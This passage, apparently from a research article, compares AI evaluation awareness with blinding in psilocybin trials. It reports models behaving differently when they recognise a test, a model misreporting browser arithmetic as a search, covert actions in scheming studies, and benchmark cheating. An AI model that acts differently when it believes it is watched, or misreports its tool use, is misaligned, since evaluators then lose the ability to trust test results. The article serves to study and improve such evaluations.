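A more likely reason is that the benchmarks left different amounts of room for change. The models rarely gave harmful or misaligned answers to Knecht and colleagues' safety and alignment items, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits the effects they could find. A model that behaves badly in 2% of runs cannot improve by more than 2 points, however strongly it reacts to a test. Statisticians call this a floor effect. The harmful requests in FORTRESS are written in the style of jailbreaks and succeed far more often. On the 55 prompts that Zhuang and Aranguri used, Qwen3-32B refused in 44.7% of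 runs, so its refusals could move a long way in either direction. (They had picked those prompts because they produced the most remarks about tests, so the results may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.)

Floor effects don't explain the results on moral dilemmas and political opinions, where models have no single safe answer to settle on. The small effects there are better evidence that a remark in the middle of the reasoning often changes little.

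The position of the remark also differed, because Knecht and colleagues inserted theirs at a fixed point, while Aranguri and Bloom studied remarks where the model had written them. A model may tend to mention a test when it is deciding whether to comply, and a remark at that point could have more effect than one inserted into the middle of a plan for the answer.

The wording of the inserted sentences matters as well. Knecht and colleagues used a few general sentences that would fit any benchmark. Zhuang and Aranguri took runs of Qwen3-32B on 52 FORTRESS prompts that had not mentioned a test, inserted more specific sentences into the model's reasoning, and generated 50 continuations for each. Five of the sentences suggested that the user was testing the model's abilities, and six suggested a test of its safety limits. Compared with a general remark about being tested, ten of the 11 changed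 the refusal rate in the expected direction, which was down for abilities and up for safety. The model refused 21.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about testing its "ability to refuse" than after one about following complex instructions.

The sentence about refusing has a similar weakness to Fan and colleagues' opening, because it names the behaviour the test would reward. Still, the experiment shows that remarks about tests can shift behaviour in opposite directions. General remarks, or a mixture of remarks with opposite effects, could have little effect on average even if more specific remarks have a large one.

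Removing a remark can also fail because the model writes it again. When Zhuang and Aranguri tried the before-and-after method on Qwen3-32B, the model soon made another remark of the same kind in 66% of the continuations from before the remark. If two-thirds of the "before" continuations contain the remark anyway, a true effect of 30 points will look like one of about 10. Zhuang and Aranguri concluded that the method couldn't give a clear answer for this model. Knecht and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding continuations until one was free of remarks, but often all 20 attempts contained one. Those runs provide no remark-free version to compare, and they may be the ones in which the model was most strongly disposed to treat the prompt as a test.

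Finally, a remark about being tested may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited such remarks in the reasoning of models trained not to scheme. Donnelly and colleagues note that this changed how often the models took covert actions. Information that somebody is watching is more useful to a model deciding whether to hide something than to one choosing between two answers to a moral dilemma.

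The two main studies are therefore compatible. Knecht and colleagues show that a model's remark about a test is poor evidence that the model has changed its answer, and Aranguri and Bloom show that the answer sometimes does change. Neither study gives testers a correction they could apply to another model or benchmark.

### When the decision comes before the remark

A model may say it is being tested because of the answer it was already inclined to give, just as a patient may guess that they received the drug because they improved. A model already inclined to refuse will tend to write down reasons for refusing, and "the user may be testing me" is one such reason.

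This could produce a strong correlation even if the remark had no effect. Suppose a model is going to refuse in 50 of 100 runs, and mentions a test in 30 of those and in 10 of the other 50.

| | Refuses | Complies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Does not mention a test | 20 | 40 | 33% |

In this invented example, the gap is 42 points even though deleting the remarks about safety testing would not change any answers. Zhuang and Aranguri found a similar raw gap, 45 points, between runs of Qwen3-32B with and without such remarks.

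Knecht and colleagues think their results support this explanation. If a remark affects the answer when it comes at the start of the reasoning but not a third of the way through, the model may have settled on its answer in between. Alternatively, a remark at the start may have more influence because everything else follows from it, while a later one competes with several paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers could check by stopping the model just before it first mentions a test and making it answer at once. If those early answers matched the final ones, the remark came too late to change them.

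Models also don't always act on their written reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful response in 94.4% of the runs in which it recognised a test and reasoned towards refusing.

The remark and the refusal could also have a common cause inside the model. Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which QwQ-32B made no remark about tests, whether or not they suppressed the neurons associated with such remarks. Suppressing those neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Because there were no remarks to remove, the larger fall must have had another cause, such as weaker recognition of the test or a direct effect of the neurons on refusal.

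Even if every remark came after the decision, recognition could affect behaviour. The model might recognise the test without saying so, become more likely to refuse because of it, and only then write the remark. Removing the recognition would then change the model's behaviour, but removing only the remark would not.

### Models trained to behave differently in tests

Researchers have trained models to react to tests in a known and harmless way, to find out whether a model's behaviour can depend on awareness it doesn't verbalise. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron on invented documents saying that evaluators like Python type hints (optional labels in code) and that ordinary users prefer simpler code. The trained model uses type hints more often when it is told that it is being tested, so the extra type hints show that it has acted on that information, whatever it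 writes in its reasoning.

A researcher at UK AISI ran a short series of experiments on this model. The model used type hints in about 70% of responses when told it was in a test and 12% when told it was in deployment. When it was reasoning normally, nearly all of the extra type hints came with a remark about the test. The researcher then took responses that contained such remarks and regenerated each one up to 20 times until the remarks were gone. About half of the new responses still used type hints, compared with the roughly 10% expected from a model that had stopped reacting to the test.

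Telling the model to answer without reasoning worked better, lowering the rate in tests to about 25%. This suggests that the chain of thought can pass on the effect of a test without mentioning one. For example, the model may write that the code should follow professional standards, which leads it to add type hints. The researcher therefore distinguishes awareness that the model states, awareness that shapes its reasoning without being stated, and awareness that affects the answer without passing through the reasoning. After regeneration, the second and third kinds each accounted for very roughly 15 percentage points of type-hint use across all test responses. The researcher warns that small changes to prompt wording greatly altered the results.

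Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did a similar experiment with two models, regenerating parts of the reasoning until they could detect no statements of awareness. In their main model, also based on Nemotron, type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in tests than in deployment. In a smaller replication with Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Linear probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding could still separate tests from deployment in the text without these statements, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the first model and 0.71 for the second.

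Donnelly and colleagues' model, which marks recognised tests with the symbol §, is a more direct example. It produced the symbol for nearly every question on one multiple-choice benchmark, but only 17.0% of its responses there mentioned that it was answering a test question. The symbol was rare on the harmful requests, but adding a line to the prompt stating that the interaction was an evaluation raised the symbol's rate to 94.3%.

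Researchers trained all of these models to behave differently in tests. The results show that this difference can persist after every visible remark is removed, but not how often it occurs in ordinary models. Adding type hints is also much simpler than deciding whether to deceive someone, which may require more written reasoning.

Given these experiments, a small effect from removing remarks may mean either that recognition doesn't influence the model or that the model still recognises the test and behaves accordingly. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge this, and the second reading is plausible because their models tended to repeat deleted remarks.

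### Telling a model that it is being tested

Changing the prompt avoids some of these difficulties, because the model does all of its own reasoning and the change can also affect awareness that the model doesn't verbalise. Jonnalagadda collected 32,170 runs in three rounds of experiments, mainly comparing a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant with a note telling the model that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review its response, and that they would compare the response with its behaviour in deployment.

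In the first round, eight models answered 125 prompts in each of four areas, including general knowledge, mathematics and safety. The note did not produce a statistically significant change in refusals in any of the 32 combinations of model and area. Averaged over the five closed models, the change was 0.2 percentage points. This average is precise, but it includes many knowledge and mathematics questions that no model would refuse, and the estimates for safety alone are much less certain. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.3 points to a rise of 12.7, a range that includes effects large enough to matter to a developer.

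In further runs, Jonnalagadda recorded the models' reasoning. With the note, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 7% to 45% for Qwen3-235B and from zero to 8% for Claude Opus 4.7, but hardly changed for Kimi K2. Jonnalagadda then checked whether refusals rose more on prompts where the note led Qwen3-235B to start mentioning a test than on prompts where it never mentioned one. This seemed true for safety prompts, so Jonnalagadda registered a plan and then repeated the analysis with new prompts.

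| Sample | Started mentioning a test | Change in refusals | Never mentioned a test | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 prompts | +23.8 points | 62 prompts | +1.6 points |
| Repeat | 100 prompts | +20.0 points | 92 prompts | +21.7 points |

In the repeat, refusals rose by about the same amount whether or not the model mentioned a test. Mentioning a test apparently played no part in how the note changed the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the note influences which prompts lead the model to mention a test, and those prompts may differ from the others in other ways. But the failed replication is a good reason to distrust a single positive result from this kind of analysis.

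The note had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.7, lowering its refusal rate from 58.5% to 24.6% on 65 safety prompts where the model never mentioned a test. Jonnalagadda suggests that the model may have read the message about deployment as an instruction to behave as it would there. Yet the same note made no difference to Opus on 125 safety prompts in the first round. Jonnalagadda argues that averaging over other kinds of task hid the effect, but the first-round figure covered only safety prompts, so something else about the set-up must matter. On a third set of prompts, from alignment tests, the note lowered Opus's refusals by 6.7 points and raised Qwen's by 5.4. The direction of each model's change seems fairly reliable, but not its size. Four other models showed no clear change, and none of the three messages had a detectable effect by itself.

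The second round used 200 of the prompts that Needham and colleagues had labelled as coming from tests or from deployment. The note changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 points in any of the six models. All six refused the test prompts more often than the deployment prompts, by 7.5 to 13.0 points. Test prompts contain more requests that a model ought to refuse, so this gap is not clear evidence that models behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. Jonnalagadda treats it as a correlation with the content and format of the prompts.

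*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on how a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour greatly reduced this bias and led almost all the models to mention the evaluation more often. The paper infers that unverbalised awareness of being tested was probably not causing the bias without the note, since a model that had already recognised the test would not have reacted to the note. That inference is too strong, because a model that only suspects a test may still react to confirmation.

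*Value Leakage* and Jonnalagadda both measure the effect of announcing a test. Real safety tests are usually unannounced, and a model that infers it is being tested from a clue, such as an implausibly convenient email, may react less strongly or differently than one that is told.

### A procedure for testers

A tester should first run the model without any edits before measuring whether recognition changes its behaviour. If the model almost always behaves well, or almost always behaves badly, the experiment will find little even if recognition does matter, and the tester needs harder or easier prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Gemma-3-27B already refused 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada before anyone mentioned a test, so its refusal rate could rise by less than 9 percentage points.

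The next step is to present each request both with and without the edit. The prompts should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses more of everything has become more cautious in general.

Each edit needs a control edit of similar length in the same place. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used two notes, one stating that the operator logged responses to improve the service and the other that an AI safety team reviewed the logs. Compared with no note, the first raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points and the second by 7.1. About a third of the second increase may therefore come from monitoring of any kind, leaving 4.6 points for the safety review (95% CI 3.6 to 5.7). The control is imperfect because the second note also mentions compliance with usage policies, which hints at the behaviour the reviewers want. The four models answered without a chain of thought,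 so the rise did not depend on a written remark.

For edits to the chain of thought, the control should be a reflective sentence unrelated to tests. The tester should try several positions and wordings, including remarks about both abilities and safety, and avoid endings such as "So I should". When removing remarks, the tester should report how often the model wrote them again and how many runs never produced a version without them.

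The analysis should compare each prompt with itself. Suppose that adding the test note changes the model's response from compliance to refusal on 30 of 200 prompts and from refusal to compliance on 5, so refusals rise by 12.5 percentage points. The McNemar test checks whether chance could produce a split as uneven as 30 to 5. It uses only those 35 prompts, since the other 165 contain no information about the direction of the change. If the tester runs each prompt many times, they should compare refusal rates rather than the most common answer from each set of runs, because a majority vote would hide a change from 60% to 90% refusal. Knecht and colleagues used such a vote to compare unedited runs and could have missed changes of this kind.

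If an effect appears in one model or one type of prompt, researchers should then check it on new prompts, using an analysis they fixed beforehand.

Reports should give each model's results first and pooled figures last. Qwen rose 5.4 points and Opus fell 6.7, so their average is a fall of 0.7, which describes neither model. In Knecht and colleagues' political benchmark, a remark inserted a third of the way through moved GPT-OSS-120b 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that reacted became more noncommittal, and the pooled effect was close to zero. A developer deciding whether to release one of these models needs that model's own result and margin of error.

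## Choosing a control: active placebos and low doses

Testers can insert a neutral sentence to see how much a model's behaviour changes when they insert anything at all. Trialists use active placebos for a similar reason. If the control drug makes people flush or feel drowsy, participants can't conclude from noticing an effect alone that they received the psychedelic. An ideal control would leave both arms equally sure that they had received the psychedelic and equally hopeful about it, without treating the illness.

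Nayak and colleagues found 80 randomised psychedelic studies up to 2020 that compared the drug with another substance or dose. Most of them (49) used only an inert placebo, while 16 used only an active drug, 12 used both, and 3 used only other doses of the psychedelic. Soliman, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *In the new era of psychedelic assisted therapy*, reviewed 16 publications, concluded that an ordinary placebo cannot control for expectancy, and recommended active placebos. That advice is useful only if some available drug can pass for a psychedelic, and the guess rates so far are discouraging.

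### What each control imitates

An inert placebo looks like the drug capsule but lacks the drug's effects, though the setting can produce some sensations. *What should constitute a control condition in psychedelic drug trials?* (Colloca and Fava, 2024) describes a study in which 33 students at a mock psychedelic party took a placebo that they were told was similar to psilocybin. Afterwards, 61% reported some change in perception or sensation, mostly weaker than the effects of a low dose. But those students had little reason to suspect a placebo, whereas trial participants know they may get one. In the psilocybin trial mentioned earlier, 79% of the placebo group identified their arm after the first session. The best argument for inert placebos is consistency, since researchers also use them to test other psychiatric drugs with obvious side effects, such as esketamine and quetiapine.

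Niacin, or vitamin B3, makes the skin flush and feel hot. In *Single-Dose Psilocybin Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder*, Raison, Sanacora and colleagues (2023) gave 104 people with depression either 25 mg of psilocybin or 100 mg of niacin, in identical capsules and with the same psychological support. Niacin's effects can resemble a bodily reaction to a drug, but they don't include the hours of altered perception that follow psilocybin. The bodily effects also differed. Nausea was reported by 48% of the psilocybin group and 6% of the niacin group, and headache by 66% and 24%. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought they had taken.

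In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026) asked participants in a Swedish trial with the same two doses to guess which treatment they had received. The 35 people they recruited had never taken a psychedelic and so might have mistaken niacin's flush for the start of a trip. Sixteen of 17 people on psilocybin guessed correctly, as did all 16 who answered in the niacin arm, and their average confidence was at least 9 out of 10. At the expected peak, participants rated the intensity of the experience at 7.1 out of 10 on psilocybin and 1.2 on niacin.

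Yngwe and colleagues asked for these guesses a year after dosing, when participants knew whether they had recovered. But recovery can't explain the answers in the niacin arm, because seven people there were in remission by then and nobody who answered took this as a sign of having had psilocybin.

A larger dose of niacin does no better at concealing the treatment. The review *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* reports that Ross and colleagues used 250 mg in a 2016 trial, and staff identified the treatment in 28 of 29 cases.

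*Percentage of Heavy Drinking Days Following Psilocybin-Assisted Psychotherapy vs Placebo* (Bogenschutz, Ross and colleagues, 2022) reports the alcohol use disorder trial discussed earlier, which used diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, as its control. Participants guessed correctly in 93.6% of first sessions and therapists in 92.4%. For the second session, the researchers doubled the diphenhydramine dose for most of the control group, but correct guesses rose slightly, to 94.7% among participants and 97.4% among therapists. By then everyone had a first session to compare it with. Drowsiness is also a poor imitation of psilocybin's effects. On a questionnaire about mystical experiences, first-session scores averaged 0.59 on psilocybin and 0.10 on diphenhydramine.

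Over the next 32 weeks, the psilocybin group drank heavily on 9.7% of days and the control group on 23.6%. Hope may have contributed to this difference. However, *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for relapse prevention in alcohol use disorder*, a placebo-controlled trial with 37 participants at its first follow-up, found no significant difference in drinking after four weeks or six months. Unless its blinding worked unusually well, knowing that one has taken psilocybin is not enough to keep people from drinking.

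Methylphenidate, the stimulant in the hypothetical trial described earlier, raises alertness and heart rate but doesn't cause visions or a loss of the sense of self. Bogenschutz and colleagues list it among the controls that failed to keep earlier psilocybin trials adequately blinded. It should match MDMA more closely than psilocybin, because MDMA is chemically related to amphetamine and also has stimulant effects.

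Researchers have used midazolam, a short-acting sedative, as an active placebo mainly in trials of ketamine, an anaesthetic that relieves depression quickly. Midazolam causes drowsiness, as ketamine does, but not dissociation, the feeling of being detached from one's body or surroundings. Colloca and Fava report that it did not mask the dissociation caused by higher doses of ketamine, so it is least effective at the doses where trialists most need a convincing control.

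The most successful imitation described so far is the drink from the 2019 ayahuasca trial, which 5 of 15 people mistook for ayahuasca. Nayak and colleagues note that the researchers designed it to look and taste like ayahuasca and added zinc to upset the stomach. With five wrong guesses, the Bang index in that arm was at most 0.33, compared with 1.00 for niacin in the Swedish trial. The drink probably worked better because nausea is one of the best-known effects of ayahuasca, while few people associate psilocybin with the hot face that niacin causes.

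Hiding the treatment from raters is easier than hiding it from patients. In the Swedish trial, study doctors did the ratings, and at day 8 they correctly identified 12 of 17 people on psilocybin and 15 of 17 on niacin. They may have guessed partly from who had improved. Raison and colleagues used raters who worked by telephone and did not know the treatment, the study design or which visit they were rating. This removes many clues, but the patients answering the questions may still know what they took.

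### Low doses

The control can also be a small dose of the psychedelic. Researchers in a psilocybin trial can then truthfully tell every participant that they will receive the drug, and any bodily sensations should resemble those of the full dose. The dose is hard to choose, because one too small to treat depression may also be too small to notice, and one large enough to notice may have some benefit.

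In a 2016 trial by Griffiths and colleagues, which *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* also covers, staff estimated the strength of each dose on a 10-point scale. Their estimates averaged 7.0 for the high dose and 1.7 for the low dose, so they had little trouble telling the two apart.

Goodwin et al. (2022) ran the best-known trial of this type, with funding from the psilocybin developer Compass. They randomly assigned 233 people with treatment-resistant depression to 25 mg, 10 mg or 1 mg of the drug, and measured depression with the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60.

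| | 25 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement after three weeks | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Score at least halved after three weeks | 37% | 19% | 18% |
| Nausea on the day of dosing | 22% | 7% | 1% |

The 25 mg group improved by 6.6 points more than the 1 mg group (95% CI 2.9 to 10.2). The 10 mg group improved by 2.5 points more than the 1 mg group, which could easily be chance. The researchers told therapists not to speculate about doses, but they did not ask participants to guess which dose they had received. They acknowledge that the intense effects of the two higher doses weakened the blinding.

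### When a stronger dose is also more convincing

A trial with several doses is called a dose-response design. In most of medicine, an improvement that grows with the dose is good evidence that the drug causes it, because natural recovery and attention from staff do not depend on the dose. This evidence is weaker in a psychedelic trial because participants' beliefs also depend on the dose.

Suppose that psilocybin affects depression only through hope. Everyone improves by 5 points regardless, and being convinced of having had a full dose adds another 8. If 5% of the 1 mg group are convinced, 35% of the 10 mg group and 90% of the 25 mg group, the average improvements will be

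5 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.4,

5 + 0.35 × 8 = 7.8,

5 + 0.90 × 8 = 12.2.

These results almost exactly match those in the table. The percentages were invented to fit, so the match isn't evidence that hope was responsible, but it does show that the dose-response curve can't rule out that explanation. Participants' guesses would have made it possible to check the percentages.

The 10 mg group provides some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Some people in it clearly felt something, since 8% reported anxiety on the day of dosing and nobody on 1 mg did. If any noticeable effect were enough to give people hope, and hope were enough to treat depression, far more people should have responded on 10 mg than on 1 mg, but the response rates were 19% on 10 mg and 18% on 1 mg. However, people who knew that a higher dose existed may have found a moderate trip disappointing. The comparison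 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes an advantage of up to 6.2 points for 10 mg.

A better test would compare two doses that both cause an unmistakable trip. If participants can't tell which dose they had but still improve more on the higher one, their beliefs about the dose are unlikely to explain the difference. If they improve equally, the result is harder to interpret, because the drug's benefit may have reached its maximum at the lower dose.

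### COMP005 and COMP006

Compass has since tested its synthetic psilocybin, COMP360, in two phase 3 trials, the large late-stage studies that regulators mainly rely on. COMP005 compared a single 25 mg dose with placebo in 258 people with treatment-resistant depression at 32 US sites. After six weeks, depression scores had fallen 3.6 points more with psilocybin than with placebo, according to RTTNews' *Compass Pathways Reports Positive Phase 3 Results For Psilocybin In Treatment-Resistant Depression*.

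COMP006 used a low-dose control, giving 581 people in North America and Europe 25 mg, 10 mg or 1 mg of psilocybin twice, three weeks apart (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Psilocybin drug hits 39% response rate in phase 3 depression trial*). At week 6, 25 mg was significantly better than 1 mg (ConsultantLive, *COMP360 Psilocybin Meets Primary Endpoint in Second Phase 3 Trial for TRD*, 2026), with a difference of 3.8 points (p < 0.001; Parameter). Compass completed its application for US approval in November 2026 (Kuntz, *NDA Submission Complete*, 2026).

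The table shows these results alongside those of the smaller trials of a 25 mg dose. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* describes the NHS trial.

| Trial | Control | Participants | Measured after | Advantage on MADRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raison and colleagues | Niacin | 104 | 6 weeks | 12.3 |
| NHS trial | Placebo | 60 | 3 weeks | 10.4 |
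| Yngwe and colleagues | Niacin | 35 | 8 days | 7.3 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 1 mg psilocybin | 233 | 3 weeks | 6.6 |
| COMP006 (two doses) | 1 mg psilocybin | 581 | 6 weeks | 3.8 |
| COMP005 | Placebo | 258 | 6 weeks | 3.6 |

The niacin trials found some of the largest benefits, although trials with active placebos should find smaller ones if those placebos conceal the treatment and so remove the effect of hope. Benefits vary more closely with the size of the trial than with the type of control, and small trials often report larger effects than later, bigger ones. The patients also differed, since Raison and colleagues mostly enrolled people whose depression was not treatment-resistant.

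The two phase 3 trials come closest to comparing a placebo with a low-dose control. If a 1 mg dose concealed the treatment much better than a placebo, and unblinding had inflated the results, the difference between groups should have been smaller in COMP006 than in the placebo-controlled trial. It was slightly larger, but the treatment group in COMP006 also had a second full dose, which may have added to the benefit. Data on which treatment participants in each arm thought they had received would help to settle this, but the headline results do not include them. These data would be most useful for the 10 mg group, where participants are most likely to have been unsure.

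Compass Pathways also announced that people in COMP005 who had a meaningful improvement at week 6 kept it until at least week 26, after one or two doses. This result covers only people who had already improved, so it does not show how many would have stayed well without the drug. In the Swedish trial, seven people in the niacin arm were in remission after a year, up from two at day 8.

### A control that helps or harms

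A trial measures the difference between two treatments, so any effect the control has on the illness changes the result. Suppose depression scores improve by 12 points on psilocybin and would improve by 6 without any drug. The true benefit is 6 points. If the control drug relieves depression by 2 points, the trial will show a benefit of 4, and if it worsens depression by 2 points, the trial will show a benefit of 8.

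Niacin could conceivably relieve or worsen depression. *Multilevel Mechanisms and Clinical Efficacy of Psilocybin in Depression Treatment*, a review, describes surveys in which people with moderate niacin intake had less depression and people with high intake had more, but controlled trials have not shown that niacin treats depression. A single 100 mg dose probably has little effect six weeks later. A sedative is a greater concern in a trial that measures mood or anxiety within a day or two, because it may still be calming the control group.

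The same review goes too far in calling the trial by Raison and colleagues rigorous evidence that psilocybin does more than its therapeutic setting can explain. Both arms had the same setting, but the participants very probably knew which drug they had received, and Raison and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result.

Participants' disappointment at receiving the control can do more harm than the control drug itself. Raison and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that the niacin group would improve by 10 points. It improved by 6.8, and nine people in it had left by week 6, compared with one on psilocybin. In the Swedish trial, one of 17 people on niacin was in remission after six weeks, compared with about 30% of patients given placebo in antidepressant trials. Disappointment would explain these figures, but so might more persistent depression among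 the patients.

The alcohol trial looks different. Both groups had more than halved their heavy drinking before they took any capsule, and the diphenhydramine group then stayed at about the same level, drinking heavily on 21.3% of days before the first dose and 23.6% after it. Bogenschutz and colleagues had promised a psilocybin session to everyone who completed the blinded period, if it was still safe for them, which may have softened the disappointment.

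An active placebo can also make the psychedelic look safer than it is. In the trial by Raison and colleagues, investigators attributed side effects to the study drug in 82% of the psilocybin group and 44% of the niacin group. Because niacin causes side effects of its own, the 38-point difference understates how often psilocybin causes them.

A third arm with an inert placebo would show what the control drug itself does, but would require recruiting more people. Colloca and Fava cite a Cochrane review of 21 trials outside psychedelic research, with 1,462 participants, which found no statistically significant difference between active and inert placebos. This is mildly reassuring about harm from active placebos, but it also suggests that they may seldom change a result.

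These results make the general recommendation to use active placebos hard to support for full doses of psilocybin. A control drug that nearly everyone recognises adds side effects without concealing who received psilocybin. Trialists should first give a proposed control to a small group and ask them what they think they took. If nearly all guess correctly, using an inert placebo is simpler and no less honest.

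### Active placebos for models

Testers can apply the same idea to a model by giving both conditions the same telltale signs. The simplest way is to make a neutral edit in the control condition, as Knecht and colleagues did by inserting an unrelated sentence.

The experiment with notes about logging, described in the previous section, resembles a trial with both an inert and an active placebo, because it included prompts with no note as well as prompts with a neutral note. Like niacin, the neutral note was an imperfect match, because it left out the other note's mention of usage policies.

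An active placebo in a drug trial should keep participants' beliefs about their treatment the same while the drug varies. The closer equivalent in AI testing is a harmless task with the same cues as a risky one, such as an invented company, an implausibly convenient email and a note that someone will score the work. A neutral edit does the reverse of an active placebo, because it changes only what the model has been told about a test.

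Suppose an agent has to reorganise a company's files. In the risky version of the task, it can finish only by bypassing an access restriction, and in the harmless version, it already has permission. Testers record how often it stops to ask a person. The figures in this example are invented.

| | No test-like cues | Test-like cues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 10% | 25% |
| Risky task | 40% | 70% |

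A tester who compared the risky task with cues (70%) to an ordinary harmless task (10%) would find a difference of 60 points and might attribute all of it to the model's caution about risk. The matched comparison, with cues in both tasks, gives a difference of 45 points. The other 15 points are the model's general reaction to the cues, which also occurs on harmless tasks.

This control helps show what a round of safety training has changed. If, after training, the agent asks more often in the risky task with cues but not in the harmless one, it has become more careful about risk, at least in tests. If it asks more often in both, it may have become more hesitant in general, or more sensitive to signs of a test.

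The cues must also produce the same belief about being tested in both versions, which is harder than making the versions look the same. An opportunity to do something forbidden is itself a clue, so a model may identify the risky task as a test more often even when everything else is identical. Testers should ask the model whether each kind of transcript comes from a test and compare the answers, as trialists compare participants' guesses across arms.

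Even a matched control that works well does not show how the model will behave in deployment. A trialist needs only the difference between two arms, but a developer needs the rate itself. In this example, the rate that matters to users is the 40% in the risky task without cues, which a tester who ran only the two versions with cues would never see. Subtracting one of those versions' rates from the other would also overstate the effect of risk in ordinary use, giving 45 points instead of 30, because here the cues and the risk reinforce each other.

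A comparison between two models can also be unfair even when both get the same cue. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than its predecessor on the original task, and 46 points less often with the line about a benchmark in both prompts. The line affected one model far more than the other, so the comparison with the cue would exaggerate how much less the newer model cheats without it.

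Testers could also borrow the dose-response design by adding one cue that the model is being tested, then two, then five, and measuring how its behaviour changes. This has the same weakness as the psilocybin trials, because adding cues makes the prompt more convincing as a test but also longer, stranger and more likely to hint at what the testers want. Testers also cannot extrapolate from the results to behaviour in real use, because even the test with no added cues may contain signs that the model recognises and the testers have missed.

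Developers can match the test to deployment only by adding the cues to deployment too, for example by telling the model in every real conversation that its work may be part of an evaluation. If the model then suspected a test equally often in both settings, that suspicion would no longer make the test inaccurate. But users would face side effects, such as more refusals of harmless requests. The model might also learn to ignore a notice that appears everywhere and rely on other clues to tell the two settings apart.

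## Making AI tests resemble real use

Developers can remove signs of testing from the test instead of adding them to deployment. Researchers running trials of strong drugs can't do this, because the drug itself causes the telltale effects. They can only try to imitate those effects in the control group. AI testers wrote most of the signs in their tests, so they can rewrite them or replace them with material from real use.

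### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this with ChatGPT conversations, a method the company calls deployment simulation. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. A separate automated audit looks for faults that nobody has listed yet. If 30 of 100,000 replies show a particular fault, the developer forecasts a rate of 30 per 100,000 after release, and can later check that forecast by grading real replies in the same way.

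Real users wrote the requests, so little in them suggests a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test. Because the rates for replayed and real conversations are so close, recognition should hardly distort the result. However, this check was favourable because, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. Before a release, those replies come from an older model, and the source of a transcript affects how test-like it seems.

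The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of them. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, partly because many rates hardly changed.

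The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that users' requests were the same and only OpenAI's imitation of the product could differ. Most of the largest errors remained. A model can therefore behave differently in a replay without noticing that it is in one, for example because a tool doesn't respond as it would in the real product.

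### What replay leaves out

Replay works best for common failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers could sample more risky conversations and correct for this afterwards, but old conversations will still contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

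Long agentic tasks are also difficult because the method regenerates one reply, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and earlier actions. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge was then shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But the researchers had improved the simulator and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, so a judge not involved in this process might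 do better.

Privacy also limits what researchers can replay. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from companies that build their own products on its models. It also excluded conversations with attached files because its system could not process them. The forecasts therefore describe consumer chat much better than they describe office work.

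Outside auditors have no access to these private conversations, so OpenAI also tried forecasting from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common. OpenAI warns that people who volunteer their chats may hold back sensitive ones, and that the ways people use AI have changed since the chats were collected.

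### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated workplace

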